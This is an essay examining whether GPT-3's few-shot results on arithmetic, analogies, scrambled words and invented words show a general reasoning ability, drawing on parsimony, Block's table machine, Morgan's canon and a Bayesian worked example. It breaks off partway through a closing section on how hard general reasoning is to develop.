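# Does few-shot success show that a language model has a general reasoning ability?

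## What GPT-3 did in 2020 and the explanations offered

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for it to complete. The method became widely known with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020. Given some examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could add numbers, answer analogy questions from a college entrance exam and use made-up words in sentences. Some readers took this as a sign of a general reasoning ability, meaning a single capacity to work out and apply the rules of many unrelated tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others thought GPT-3 had learned many narrow skills, each limited to one family of tasks, and that the examples merely called up the right one.

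One question is whether few-shot success guarantees a general reasoning ability. Another is whether it makes that ability likely without guaranteeing it. The answers for GPT-3 may not hold for the language models of 2026, many of which have been further trained to write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

### Pretraining and the few-shot prompt

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that average about 0.7 of a word in GPT-3's case. Given a series of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe pretraining GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion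 tokens of text, most of it from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. They trained seven smaller models in the same way to see how size affected the results.

Anything the network learns about addition or translation during pretraining comes from learning to predict text in which they occur. It gets no separate training in either.

Once pretraining is over, a prompt can draw on what the network has learned. A few-shot prompt for addition might read:

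> What is 48 plus 76? 124
> What is 15 plus 62? 77
> What is 39 plus 25? 64
> What is 81 plus 17?

If it succeeds, the model continues with 98. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction in ordinary language. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make p_θ(next token | preceding tokens) high across the training text. A few-shot prompt leaves θ unchanged and changes only the text the model conditions on, so the model computes p_θ(answer | example 1, …, example K, new question). Any improvement that comes from material in the prompt is called in-context learning, though the term does not imply that the model learns anything in the everyday sense.

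### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tasks, drew 2,000 random problems for each, and counted an answer as right only if it was exactly right. The two-digit problems used whole numbers from 0 to 99, the three-digit problems numbers from 0 to 999, and so on. The composite task combined three one-digit numbers, as in 6+(4*8). These are the percentages that GPT-3 got right:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
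|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
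| One-digit composite | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Accuracy depended heavily on model size. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time even with examples, and it got less than 10% right on every other arithmetic task.

The explanation of such scores that credits the model with the least ability is memorization, meaning that it reproduces answers that were in its training text. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for each three-digit problem in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and used the equivalent forms for subtraction. They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. They also found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests an error in calculation more than an error in recall.

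This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not answer three-digit problems by recalling them whole, but weaker evidence about anything else. The search looked for only two written forms, so it would miss a sum laid out in a column or a table. It also did not cover two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems, few enough for a network of this size to store. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, later examined whether accuracy is correlated with how often a problem's numbers occur in the training text.

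If GPT-3 was calculating, it was not using the method taught in schools, or at least not reliably. Suppose it added one column at a time, with the same small chance of error in each. Its score of 80.4% on three-digit addition would then mean about 93% accuracy per column, and we would expect it to score about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit sums. It actually scored 25.5% and 9.3%. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* suggests a likely reason. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, does not split numbers into single digits, so any addition procedure GPT-3 had learned probably did not work digit by digit. Whatever procedure it used did not extend to longer numbers as we would expect if it had grasped the rule. However, GPT-3 had to answer immediately, without written working, and many people who know the rule would do badly at five-digit sums under that condition.

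### Analogies and scrambled words

The analogy test had 374 multiple-choice questions of a kind that the SAT, the American college entrance exam, included until 2005. A typical question gives the pair "audacious" and "boldness" and five other pairs to choose from. The right choice is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy", because those words are related in the same way. GPT-3 scored 53.7% zero-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 65.2% few-shot. College applicants had averaged 57%, and guessing would score about 20%.

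For judging few-shot prompting, GPT-3's zero-shot score matters more than the comparison with applicants. GPT-3 achieved about three quarters of its few-shot margin over guessing without seeing any examples, so most of whatever ability it used on the analogies came from pretraining.

With scrambled words it was the other way round. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 common English words of between 5 and 14 letters, distorted each in one of five ways, and had the model recover the original. The few-shot prompts held 100 examples. The scores are again percentages:

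| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Anagram of all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt = opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters moved round in a cycle | lyinevitab = inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram of all but the first and last letters | criroptuon = corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
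| Word spelled backwards | stcejbo = objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

In four of the five tasks, the model's success depended almost entirely on the examples. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appears to learn these tasks during the test, since it can hardly do them without examples. They also thought such artificial puzzles were unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though they could not be certain of this. Of the 2020 results, this is the best candidate for task learning, which means using the prompt's examples to work out a rule that the model did not already have.

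The bottom row shows that GPT-3 reversed less than half a percent of words correctly, even with a hundred examples. For a person, reversal is surely the simplest of the five rules to state, and it has only one right answer, whereas an anagram may require a search through possible words. The score does not establish that GPT-3 had no general ability to infer rules, because a model can fail by not finding the rule or by finding it and being unable to carry it out. GPT-3 received tokens, not letters, and would have had to take the tokens apart to reverse a word. The other four tasks posed the same difficulty, though, and it did not prevent GPT-3 from having some success on them. Such uneven scores are hard to explain by a single capacity, but unsurprising if the model had picked up several unequal skills.

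### Invented words and the wug test

The experiment with invented words was much smaller than the others. Brown and colleagues made up six words and defined each one. For example, a "whatpu" was a small furry animal, a "farduddle" was a fast jump up and down, and to "screeg" something was to swing a sword at it. A human wrote the example sentence for "whatpu", and GPT-3 wrote one for each of the other five words in turn, with the earlier definitions and sentences still in the prompt. The researchers did this in one sitting, without retries or omissions, and judged every sentence a correct or at least plausible use of the word. The least natural was the last, in which people "screeghed at each other" before going outside for ice cream.

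The blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote a long critique of the GPT-3 paper within days of its release, found this more remarkable than most of the other results and complained that its authors had made so little of it. They had tried six words, by the blogger's count, reported success each time, and never run a larger sample or computed a score. (The count should be five, since a human wrote the first sentence.)

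nostalgebraist also compared the task to the wug test, a classic experiment on children's language, and the comparison has stuck to GPT-3 in the debate that followed. The two procedures differ in a way that matters. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them that it was a wug. A second animal appeared. "There are two of them," the experimenter said, and left the next sentence for the child to finish: "There are two ____." Other cards tested the past tense. A man knows how to rick, he is ricking, he did the same thing yesterday, so what did he do yesterday? Berko used nonsense words because a child who says "dogs" may simply remember having heard it. No child can have heard "wugs", so a child who supplies it must have a rule for extending the plural to new words.

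The wug test withholds a grammatical form of a word and checks whether the child can produce it. GPT-3 was given a new word and its meaning, and had to write a suitable sentence using the word. One can often do that by treating the word as an ordinary example of the category named in the definition. GPT-3's sentence for "Burringo" was about a car that somebody's father drives to work every day, which could describe any car. The model did produce some new forms, the plural "farduddles" and the oddly spelled past tense "screeghed", but nobody set out to test them.

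Even a full pass on the wug test would show less than people in the debate have sometimes wanted it to show. A rule for plurals that works on any new noun is a real generalization, but it is still a narrow skill. Berko inferred from children's success only that they had particular rules of English word formation, and children may learn those rules at different times. When she asked what to call a man whose job is to zib, every adult said "zibber", but only 11% of the children did.

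### Memorization, narrow skills or general reasoning

Three hypotheses could explain the successes. One is that the model had memorized the answers from its training text. The search of that text makes this implausible for three-digit arithmetic. In the tests with invented words, the model could not have memorized an answer for the word itself, but it may have memorized sentences of the same form.

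The narrow-skill hypothesis holds that GPT-3 learned procedures for addition, analogies and many other tasks during pretraining, and that the prompt's examples served for task recognition, showing which of those tasks to continue. Under this hypothesis, the model could do real computation and correctly answer problems that nobody had ever written down, but it could not succeed on a task whose rule it hadn't already learned.

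According to the general-reasoning hypothesis, GPT-3 used a single capacity to work out each rule from the examples and apply it. The hypothesis requires task learning, but task learning alone would not establish it. A model could learn new letter puzzles from examples but fail at new number puzzles, in which case its ability to learn from prompts would be narrow.

Brown and colleagues said they chose the terms "few-shot" and "in-context learning" to leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognizes a pattern from its training. They described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in a new format, and at the far end it learns an entirely new skill. They thought GPT-3's position probably varied from task to task. In their view, translation must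 have been learned in pretraining, whereas word scrambling and the nonsense-word tasks seemed especially likely to be learned from scratch.

If their guess is right, no single hypothesis covers everything GPT-3 did. Either way, few-shot success does not entail general reasoning, because a system with a separate skill for each task in the tables, and a good way of telling which one a prompt required, would produce the same scores. It is harder to say whether few-shot success makes general reasoning likely. Some of those who answered nostalgebraist's critique argued that it does, because one general ability is a simpler explanation than many separate ones.

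### Why would anyone need fifty examples of addition?

nostalgebraist pressed the choice between narrow skill and general reasoning on the arithmetic results in particular. Grant that GPT-3 was not looking up answers. It might have formed an internal model of real arithmetic from the many related numbers in its training text. Or it might have developed a generic capacity for abstract tasks, of which arithmetic is just one. A model with the generic capacity could also pick up what the blogger called "fake arithmetics", in which the plus and minus signs have non-standard meanings, provided the prompt contained suitable examples. The blogger thought that GPT-3 was probably doing some of each but doubted that the generic capacity amounted to much, since there was little reason to expect a very large model of language to develop one.

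According to nostalgebraist, a model that knows only real arithmetic should not need examples to show that the plus sign has its usual meaning, because it has no other meaning to choose from. A generic reasoner would need examples to pick out one formal system from the vast number of possible ones, but it should not need many. The few-shot arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved problems, and nostalgebraist wondered what the fiftieth could show that the first forty-nine had not. It might rule out a perverse system in which addition works normally except that 52 means 37, but nobody who can add needs that ruled out.

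In some of GPT-3's tests, the first example helped far more than the later ones. In two-digit addition, it raised accuracy by 22.7 percentage points, while all the others together added 0.4. nostalgebraist noticed the same pattern in a graph of GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where the score jumped with the first example and then stayed nearly flat. In four-digit addition, however, the later examples raised accuracy from 14.0% to 25.5%, and that gain needs an explanation.

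The gains from added examples are weaker evidence of general reasoning than one reader of the critique thought. The reader took them as near-proof, arguing that since the model's weights don't change, the gains must come from an ability to pick up patterns on the spot. But a pretrained model predicts how a text continues, and a text with one question in it can continue in many ways, including with a wrong answer or another question. More examples can make the right kind of continuation more probable without teaching the model how to solve anything. Brown and colleagues report a case where this seems to have happened. In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and an ordinary language model has no way of knowing that the answer should be exactly one word. GPT-3 got 72.5% right with one fill-in-the-blank example and 86.4% with more. The extra examples are unlikely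 to have taught it how stories end, but they made clear what kind of answer belonged in the blank.

The puzzle weakens the claim that the arithmetic scores reflect learning from examples, but it does not show that a model with a narrow skill would gain nothing from examples, since recognition can be a matter of degree. Nostalgebraist's fake arithmetics suggest a test that would separate the explanations, which is to alter the rules of a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. The GPT-3 paper included no such test for arithmetic, and the existing results came later.

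In a review added later to the critique *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the blogger nostalgebraist stood by most of it, including the objection to calling few-shot prompting a kind of learning. But nostalgebraist withdrew some things, including the post's confidence that a scaled-up model is fundamentally like a smaller one. The blogger still believed this but conceded that it had never been the consensus the post made it out to be.

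### What counts as general reasoning

People disagree partly because they have meant different things by general reasoning ability. For nostalgebraist, it is a non-linguistic ability to learn arbitrary formal systems, whether or not they have anything to do with English. On that definition, the results that count are arithmetic and perhaps the scrambled words. The analogies and invented words are nearly irrelevant, because a model could do well at both through an excellent command of English.

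Several people who replied to the critique meant something broader by general reasoning. They counted the analogies and the new words as evidence alongside the arithmetic, and one doubted that reasoning about language differs in any important way from reasoning about formal systems. The broader sense makes general reasoning easier to support, since more of the results bear on it. It also makes the claim less surprising, because an ability that appears mainly in handling English is roughly what one would hope for from training on a vast amount of English.

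Before GPT-3, François Chollet (2019) took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure takes account of the range of tasks, the knowledge built into the system, the experience it has had and how far new situations differ from old ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they could not have anticipated, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Chollet did not present this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

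Chollet argued for controlling for experience because, with unlimited training data, a developer can reach any level of skill at a given task even if the system can barely generalize. He distinguished local generalization, which is coping with new cases of a known task, from extreme generalization, which is coping with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A narrow skill generalizes locally, so a system could correctly answer any number of sums that never appeared in its training text without getting closer to extreme generalization.

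This also weakens the comparison between GPT-3 and college applicants. Chollet pointed out that we can infer something about a person's general intelligence from their skill at chess, because people aren't born knowing chess and have to use general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill another way. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its score of 65.2% on analogies may not mean what the same score would mean for a teenager.

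His measure is hard to apply to GPT-3, however, because it is unclear what counts as the learner. If it is the whole training process, GPT-3's experience is enormous, since Brown and colleagues acknowledged that it saw far more text than a human does in a lifetime. If it is the finished network reading a prompt, the experience shrinks to a few dozen examples, but everything from pretraining becomes built-in knowledge, which the measure also discounts. Either way, a high score on a familiar task earns little credit. If the training text contained nothing like the scrambled-word tasks, they earn more credit than the analogies or two-digit sums, because GPT-3 could barely unscramble words without examples.

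## The argument that general reasoning is the simplest explanation

A reader commenting on nostalgebraist's *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* argued that a general reasoning ability would explain GPT-3's success at arithmetic, SAT questions and the "wug test", while memorization would not. The reader found it unparsimonious to suppose instead that GPT-3 had learned some basic math and some basic skill with words but had no general reasoning ability. Parsimony is the principle that, among explanations that fit the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that assumes less.

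Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. GPT-3 succeeded at several tasks that have little in common.
2. Memorization does not explain those successes.
3. One general reasoning ability explains them all, whereas the alternative needs a separate skill for each.
4. The explanation that assumes less is more likely to be true.
5. So GPT-3 probably has a general reasoning ability.

The reader put this tentatively and acknowledged that the arithmetic might have a mundane explanation. The reader thought the dispute ultimately depended on priors, meaning how probable each side thought general reasoning was before seeing the results. Step 2 is at least plausible for three-digit sums and is granted in the rest of this section, but steps 3 and 4 are harder to accept.

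### A reply about language

nostalgebraist's narrower definition of general reasoning, which leaves out the analogies and the invented words, takes away most of what the parsimony argument had to work with. A single explanation is attractive when it unifies several facts, and on that definition little more than the arithmetic is left.

The reader's rejoinder was that this line between language and formal systems may not matter, and another commenter placed both on one continuum.

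A machine, at least, can do arithmetic without any English, as a pocket calculator does. But the reader's argument has a problem even if we ignore the line and count every success. GPT-3's excellent command of English could account for both the analogies and the invented words. The supposedly unparsimonious list of separate skills would then have only two main items, English and arithmetic.

### Does success guarantee general reasoning?

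The parsimony argument concludes only that general reasoning is probable. The commenter who took the gains from added examples as near-proof made a stronger claim, that general reasoning "follows" from those gains because the weights stay the same.

Few-shot success doesn't show that a model has a general reasoning ability, because the examples may only have shown the model which of its existing skills to use. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist points out that a few-shot score depends both on whether the model can guess what the prompt's writer wants and on whether it can do it. People tend to read the score as a measure only of whether the model can do the task. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't separate the two abilities, since larger models are usually better at both. The score can also understate what a model can do, because a model that misreads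 the task will fail at something it could have done.

The best-known argument that no amount of success could guarantee a general ability comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considered the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he thought, no intelligence.

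There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every one in which at least one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say at each turn, and stores the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. It will reply sensibly for an hour no matter what the person types. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only searches a list and the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

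Block denied that this argument would let us credit any machine's intelligence to its builders. If engineers gave a machine general principles of learning and problem solving, he replied, the intelligence it then showed would be its own. The list-searching machine is different because somebody thought of each of its replies in advance. He compared it to a man who seems to be a chess genius until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

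Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If he is right, enough of the right behavioral tests might settle whether a system is intelligent, whereas on Block's view they never could. The disagreement hardly matters for GPT-3. Ten kinds of sum, 374 analogies, five letter puzzles and a handful of invented words are far from a complete test of behavior, and neither philosopher would take success on them as a guarantee of intelligence.

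However, Block's machine is not a plausible account of how GPT-3 works. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its prompts can be 2,048 tokens long, so a table with an entry for every full-length prompt would need more than 10^9,600 entries, while GPT-3 has only 175 billion weights. A system that handles far more cases than it could store has to compute something. Block's machine shows that a system can succeed without general reasoning, but it gives us no reason to think that GPT-3 did.

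### Narrow systems that did similar work

Programs that people actually built are more realistic examples. Analogies are a better test than addition, because a machine can obviously add without reasoning in general, while many people consider analogies central to human thought. Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, ran a much simpler program on the same 374 SAT questions fifteen years before GPT-3.

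In 2005 Turney, in *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis*, started from the idea that two pairs of words are analogous if they occur in similar phrases. His program handles a pair such as quart and volume as follows:

1. It looks up ten near-synonyms of each word in an automatically compiled thesaurus, swaps them in one at a time to make variants of the pair, and keeps the three variants that turn up together most often in short phrases.
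2. It searches about 50 billion words of text from American academic websites for phrases in which one to three words separate the members of the pair.
3. It turns the words in between into patterns, some with wild cards, and counts how often each of the 4,000 commonest patterns joins the pair in either order. Each pair now has a row of 8,000 numbers.
4. It compresses every row to 300 numbers with singular value decomposition, a standard method of approximating a large table by a smaller one.

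To compare two pairs, the program takes their rows, r₁ and r₂, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

The cosine is 1 when two rows have the same proportions. The program averages the cosines of the variants that match at least as well as the original pairs, then picks the choice with the highest average. For quart and volume, the correct answer, mile and distance, averaged 0.68, and the runner-up, friction and heat, averaged 0.43.

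The program got 210 questions right and 160 wrong, and skipped four because the words never occurred together. Including the credit a random guess would earn on those four, it scored 56.4%. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one, and 65.2% in the few-shot test, the only test in which it did clearly better than the program.

(The figure of 57% for college applicants, which both Turney and the GPT-3 paper use for comparison, is softer than it looks. It is the average for all 78 verbal questions on the SAT, and Turney's later paper, *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, has to assume that the analogies are about as hard as the rest. They may be somewhat harder, in which case 57% is a little too high.)

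Beyond the SAT, Turney's program could also sort phrases such as "laser printer" by how the two words are related. But it still made only one kind of comparison, and counting the words between "quart" and "volume" is not general reasoning in any sense of the term.

No older system did quite what GPT-3 did with invented words, but one had been built for the test that everyone compared it to. In the 1980s, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small neural network to put verbs into the past tense. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), they said they chose the task because many people saw it as proof that children acquire rules. Young children first get a few common verbs right, including irregular ones such as "went". Later they begin to say "goed" and "wented". At about the same stage, they can form the past tense of verbs they have never heard,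 as when Berko's subjects turned "rick" into "ricked". A child who only repeated what adults say would not make these errors or form the past tense of a new verb.

The network has a set of input units for the sounds of a verb and a set of output units for the sounds of its past tense, with a connection from every input to every output. All the connections start at zero. Each output unit i adds up the weights from the inputs that are on,

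net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j,

where a_j is 1 if input j is on and 0 if it is off. It then switches on with a probability that rises with the amount by which this sum exceeds the unit's threshold. In training, the network receives a verb and its correct past tense. If a unit is off when it should be on, the training procedure slightly raises the weights from the active inputs and lowers the threshold. If it is on when it should be off, the procedure does the opposite. There is nothing more to the learning than that. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012), the network had 460 units on each side, and so 211,600 connections. After 84,000 rounds of training on 420 verbs, it gave the right past tense for almost all of them.

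Rumelhart and McClelland's network also reproduced the general trends in children's errors, including the period when children add the regular ending to irregular verbs. Critics have argued ever since about how well the network handles verbs outside its training set. The present argument requires only that a network can behave as if it followed a rule when no rule is written anywhere inside it. Rumelhart and McClelland borrow the example of a honeycomb. A simple rule can describe its regular hexagons, but they form because balls of wax press against one another, not because the wax contains the rule.

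The two programs show that success at such tasks is weak evidence of general reasoning if we take the tasks one at a time, though they don't show how GPT-3 works. A defender of the parsimony argument can reply that we should consider the tasks together. Different people built the calculator, the analogy program and the past-tense network for different purposes, whereas GPT-3 is a single network that nobody designed for any of these tasks. It would be a strange coincidence if one network had acquired so many unrelated skills with nothing to connect them. I think most of the argument's appeal comes from this point, and to judge it we need to know what makes one explanation simpler than another.

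### What does parsimony count?

General reasoning is the simpler explanation if we count only kinds of ability, because it involves one ability instead of a list. But even a general reasoner can't answer an SAT analogy without knowing what "audacious" means, so under either hypothesis GPT-3 must also have a great deal of particular knowledge. The general-reasoning hypothesis also needs extra assumptions to explain GPT-3's failures, such as that tokens made it harder to reverse words and that the lack of written working made five-digit sums harder. These assumptions may be true, but the narrow-skill hypothesis needs them less, because it doesn't imply that GPT-3 would be good at everything.

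The commenter dxu drew the opposite conclusion from the uneven results. GPT-3 succeeded at several tasks that smaller models had failed, and networks of this type are not especially suited to arithmetic, so dxu took the appearance of any arithmetic ability as strong evidence that the model could generalize. But nostalgebraist looked at the same graphs and saw a basic skill that emerged only at the largest scale, and noisily even then. Dxu's point is evidence against memorization, but it is less helpful for distinguishing general reasoning from a narrow skill, since a procedure for addition could also appear only once a network is large enough to hold it.

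Another way to measure simplicity is by length of description. In the version that statisticians use, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that makes

L(H) + L(D | H)

smallest, where L(H) is the length of the shortest full description of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever we must add to recover the data from it. By this measure the brevity of the phrase "general reasoning" is worth nothing. A program for addition takes a few lines. Nobody in 2020 could have written down a program for general reasoning, so nobody knew how long its description would be.

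A general ability might still win if there were enough tasks. Suppose that describing it takes G symbols, that adapting it to each task takes g more, and that a separate skill for one task takes s. The general ability gives the shorter description of N tasks when G + Ng < Ns, or, provided that s is greater than g, when

N > G / (s − g).

A list of task-specific skills is probably a shorter explanation than general reasoning for a handful of tasks, but it might not be for many thousands. The argument for general reasoning therefore gets stronger as the variety of tasks grows. The tasks in the GPT-3 paper are few enough, and similar enough, that it's hard to say which explanation is shorter.

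A third measure is how readily training would produce each kind of ability. This measure is arguably the most relevant, because GPT-3 was produced by many small adjustments to its weights, each meant to make it slightly better at predicting the next token, and not by a search for the shortest description. If training can reach a separate skill at addition more easily than a general ability, then separate skills are more likely, even if a general ability would be simpler to describe.

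The philosopher Elliott Sober defends a similar view of parsimony in *Ockham's Razors* (2015). He doubts that simpler explanations are generally more likely to be true, and argues that simplicity can be a guide to truth only when something about the case at hand makes it one. Philosophers often illustrate this with two students who hand in identical essays. It's more parsimonious to suppose that both copied from one source than that each wrote the essay independently. Parsimony is a good guide here because identical essays are probable if the students shared a source and almost impossible if they worked independently.

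As with the essays, finding all of GPT-3's skills in one network would be surprising if they had arisen independently, and a common cause would remove the surprise. But that cause could be the training text rather than a common ability. All the skills came from the same text, which includes sums, word puzzles, dictionaries and a great deal of ordinary English.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have argued about a similar choice for over a century. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched Tony learn to do this by poking his head through one gap after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then slowly dropping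 the useless movements. A visitor who had not seen Tony learn might have concluded that he understood how latches work.

Applied to GPT-3, Morgan's canon favors narrow skills over general reasoning as an explanation, and memorization over both where memorization is enough. This is the opposite of the conclusion the reader drew from parsimony. People sometimes equate the canon with parsimony, but Morgan did not. He granted that crediting an animal with reason often seems simpler than working out how lesser abilities combined to produce the same behavior, and he answered that simplicity is not a sure sign of truth.

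Morgan's canon can lead us to deny an animal an ability it has, which is as much an error as crediting it with one it lacks. Sober has argued that a default preference for one of these errors over the other is no substitute for evidence. Morgan later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. In 2020, there was little independent evidence either way for GPT-3. Morgan's record of how Tony had learned settled the dog's case, but nobody had a comparable record for GPT-3's arithmetic.

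The canon also allows explanations between a list of tricks and full general reasoning. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues for one of these. It points out that language models trained only to predict the next token can solve problems whose answers they could not have memorized, yet fail at some that people find trivial. It concludes that such models do more than parrot their training text but lack certain kinds of human-like reasoning. If that is right, one mechanism might explain many of GPT-3's successes and still fall well short of general reasoning. Step 3 of the argument does not allow for this possibility.

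### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to see how much work each assumption does. Set memorization aside, so that only two hypotheses remain: G, that GPT-3 has a general reasoning ability, and N, that it has narrow skills. Let E be the evidence that it succeeded at arithmetic, analogies and invented words. Then

P(G | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)].

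The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds on general reasoning before we consider the evidence. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

If a model with narrow skills has a 0.6 chance of succeeding at each of the three tasks, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of succeeding at all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If a general reasoner has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at all three, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.216, or about 3.7. Success at all three should then raise a 5% prior probability of general reasoning to about 16%, and a 30% prior to about 61%.

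One of the commenters reported a change of about this size, saying that their confidence that scaling up current techniques would lead to superintelligence had risen from below 30% to above 60% because of GPT-3. This is a different claim, but a shift that large requires evidence at least 3.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

Now drop the assumption that the three successes are independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the training text is broad enough, and the network large enough, to teach skills of this sort. If so, the model has a 0.94 chance of learning each one, and if not, only 0.09. Its overall chance of success at any single task is still 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.6. But the chance of success at all three is now

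0.6 × 0.94³ + 0.4 × 0.09³ ≈ 0.50.

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The person who began at 5% should rise only to 8%, and the one who began at 30% to 41%.

| | Ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills arise independently | 3.7 | 16% | 61% |
| Skills share a cause in training | 1.6 | 8% | 41% |

The two rows treat the general reasoner the same way, and each task is equally hard for a model with narrow skills in both. Most of the evidence for general reasoning came from assuming that narrow skills would have to arise independently, by chance. That assumption is very hard to defend for a network that learned everything from one enormous body of text.

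Adding more successes widens the gap. With ten tasks instead of three, and a general reasoner that still has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at all of them, the ratio would be about 130 if the successes were independent. That would raise even the skeptic's 5% to 87%. With the shared cause, the ratio is only about 2.5. A long list of successes is therefore much weaker evidence for general reasoning if broad training explains most of them together than if each is independent.

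The example also includes only successes. Suppose GPT-3's failures, such as its inability to reverse words, were half as likely for a general reasoner as for a model with narrow skills. The ratio of 1.6 would drop to 0.8, and the evidence as a whole would count slightly against general reasoning.

The reader who proposed the parsimony argument answered such evidence by saying that we should not expect GPT-3 to handle formal reasoning better than a fifth-grader. Another commenter added that many people would fail to work out an unfamiliar mathematical operation from a few examples, which is why IQ tests include similar problems. This is fair, but if a general reasoner can easily fail, we have less reason to expect it to succeed. If its chance of managing all three tasks is 0.5 rather than 0.8, and we still assume the shared cause, the ratio is exactly 1, so the three successes give no reason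 to prefer either hypothesis.

The parsimony argument would be stronger only if it had successes that broad training alone would not make probable. nostalgebraist thought the fake arithmetics could supply them. A model with a general ability should do roughly as well on these as on real arithmetic, or only somewhat worse, and far better than chance. Its scores should depend on how complicated the made-up system is, not on how closely it resembles real arithmetic. The reader agreed that the test was worth running, provided the prompt made clear that the operation was invented, for example by replacing the plus sign with a new symbol like "@".

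## How hard general reasoning is to develop

The reader who made the parsimony argument also wrote that people tend to think of general reasoning as the hardest ability there is, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can, would require it, and AGI seems far away. The reader called this a bias, since abilities aren't arranged like the technologies in a strategy game, where the most useful ones are the hardest to get. The reader concluded that our prior for the difficulty of general reasoning should resemble our prior for image recognition, fine motor control, chess or writing *Lord of the Rings* fan fiction. By the reader's count, GPT-3's type of network had succeeded at two of these four, and nobody had tried it on the others.

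If this is right, the person who began the Bayesian example at 5% probably began too low.

### Usefulness and difficulty

An ability can be useful without being hard to develop. It would also be circular to argue that general reasoning is hard because AGI is remote, if AGI seems remote mainly because general reasoning seems hard.

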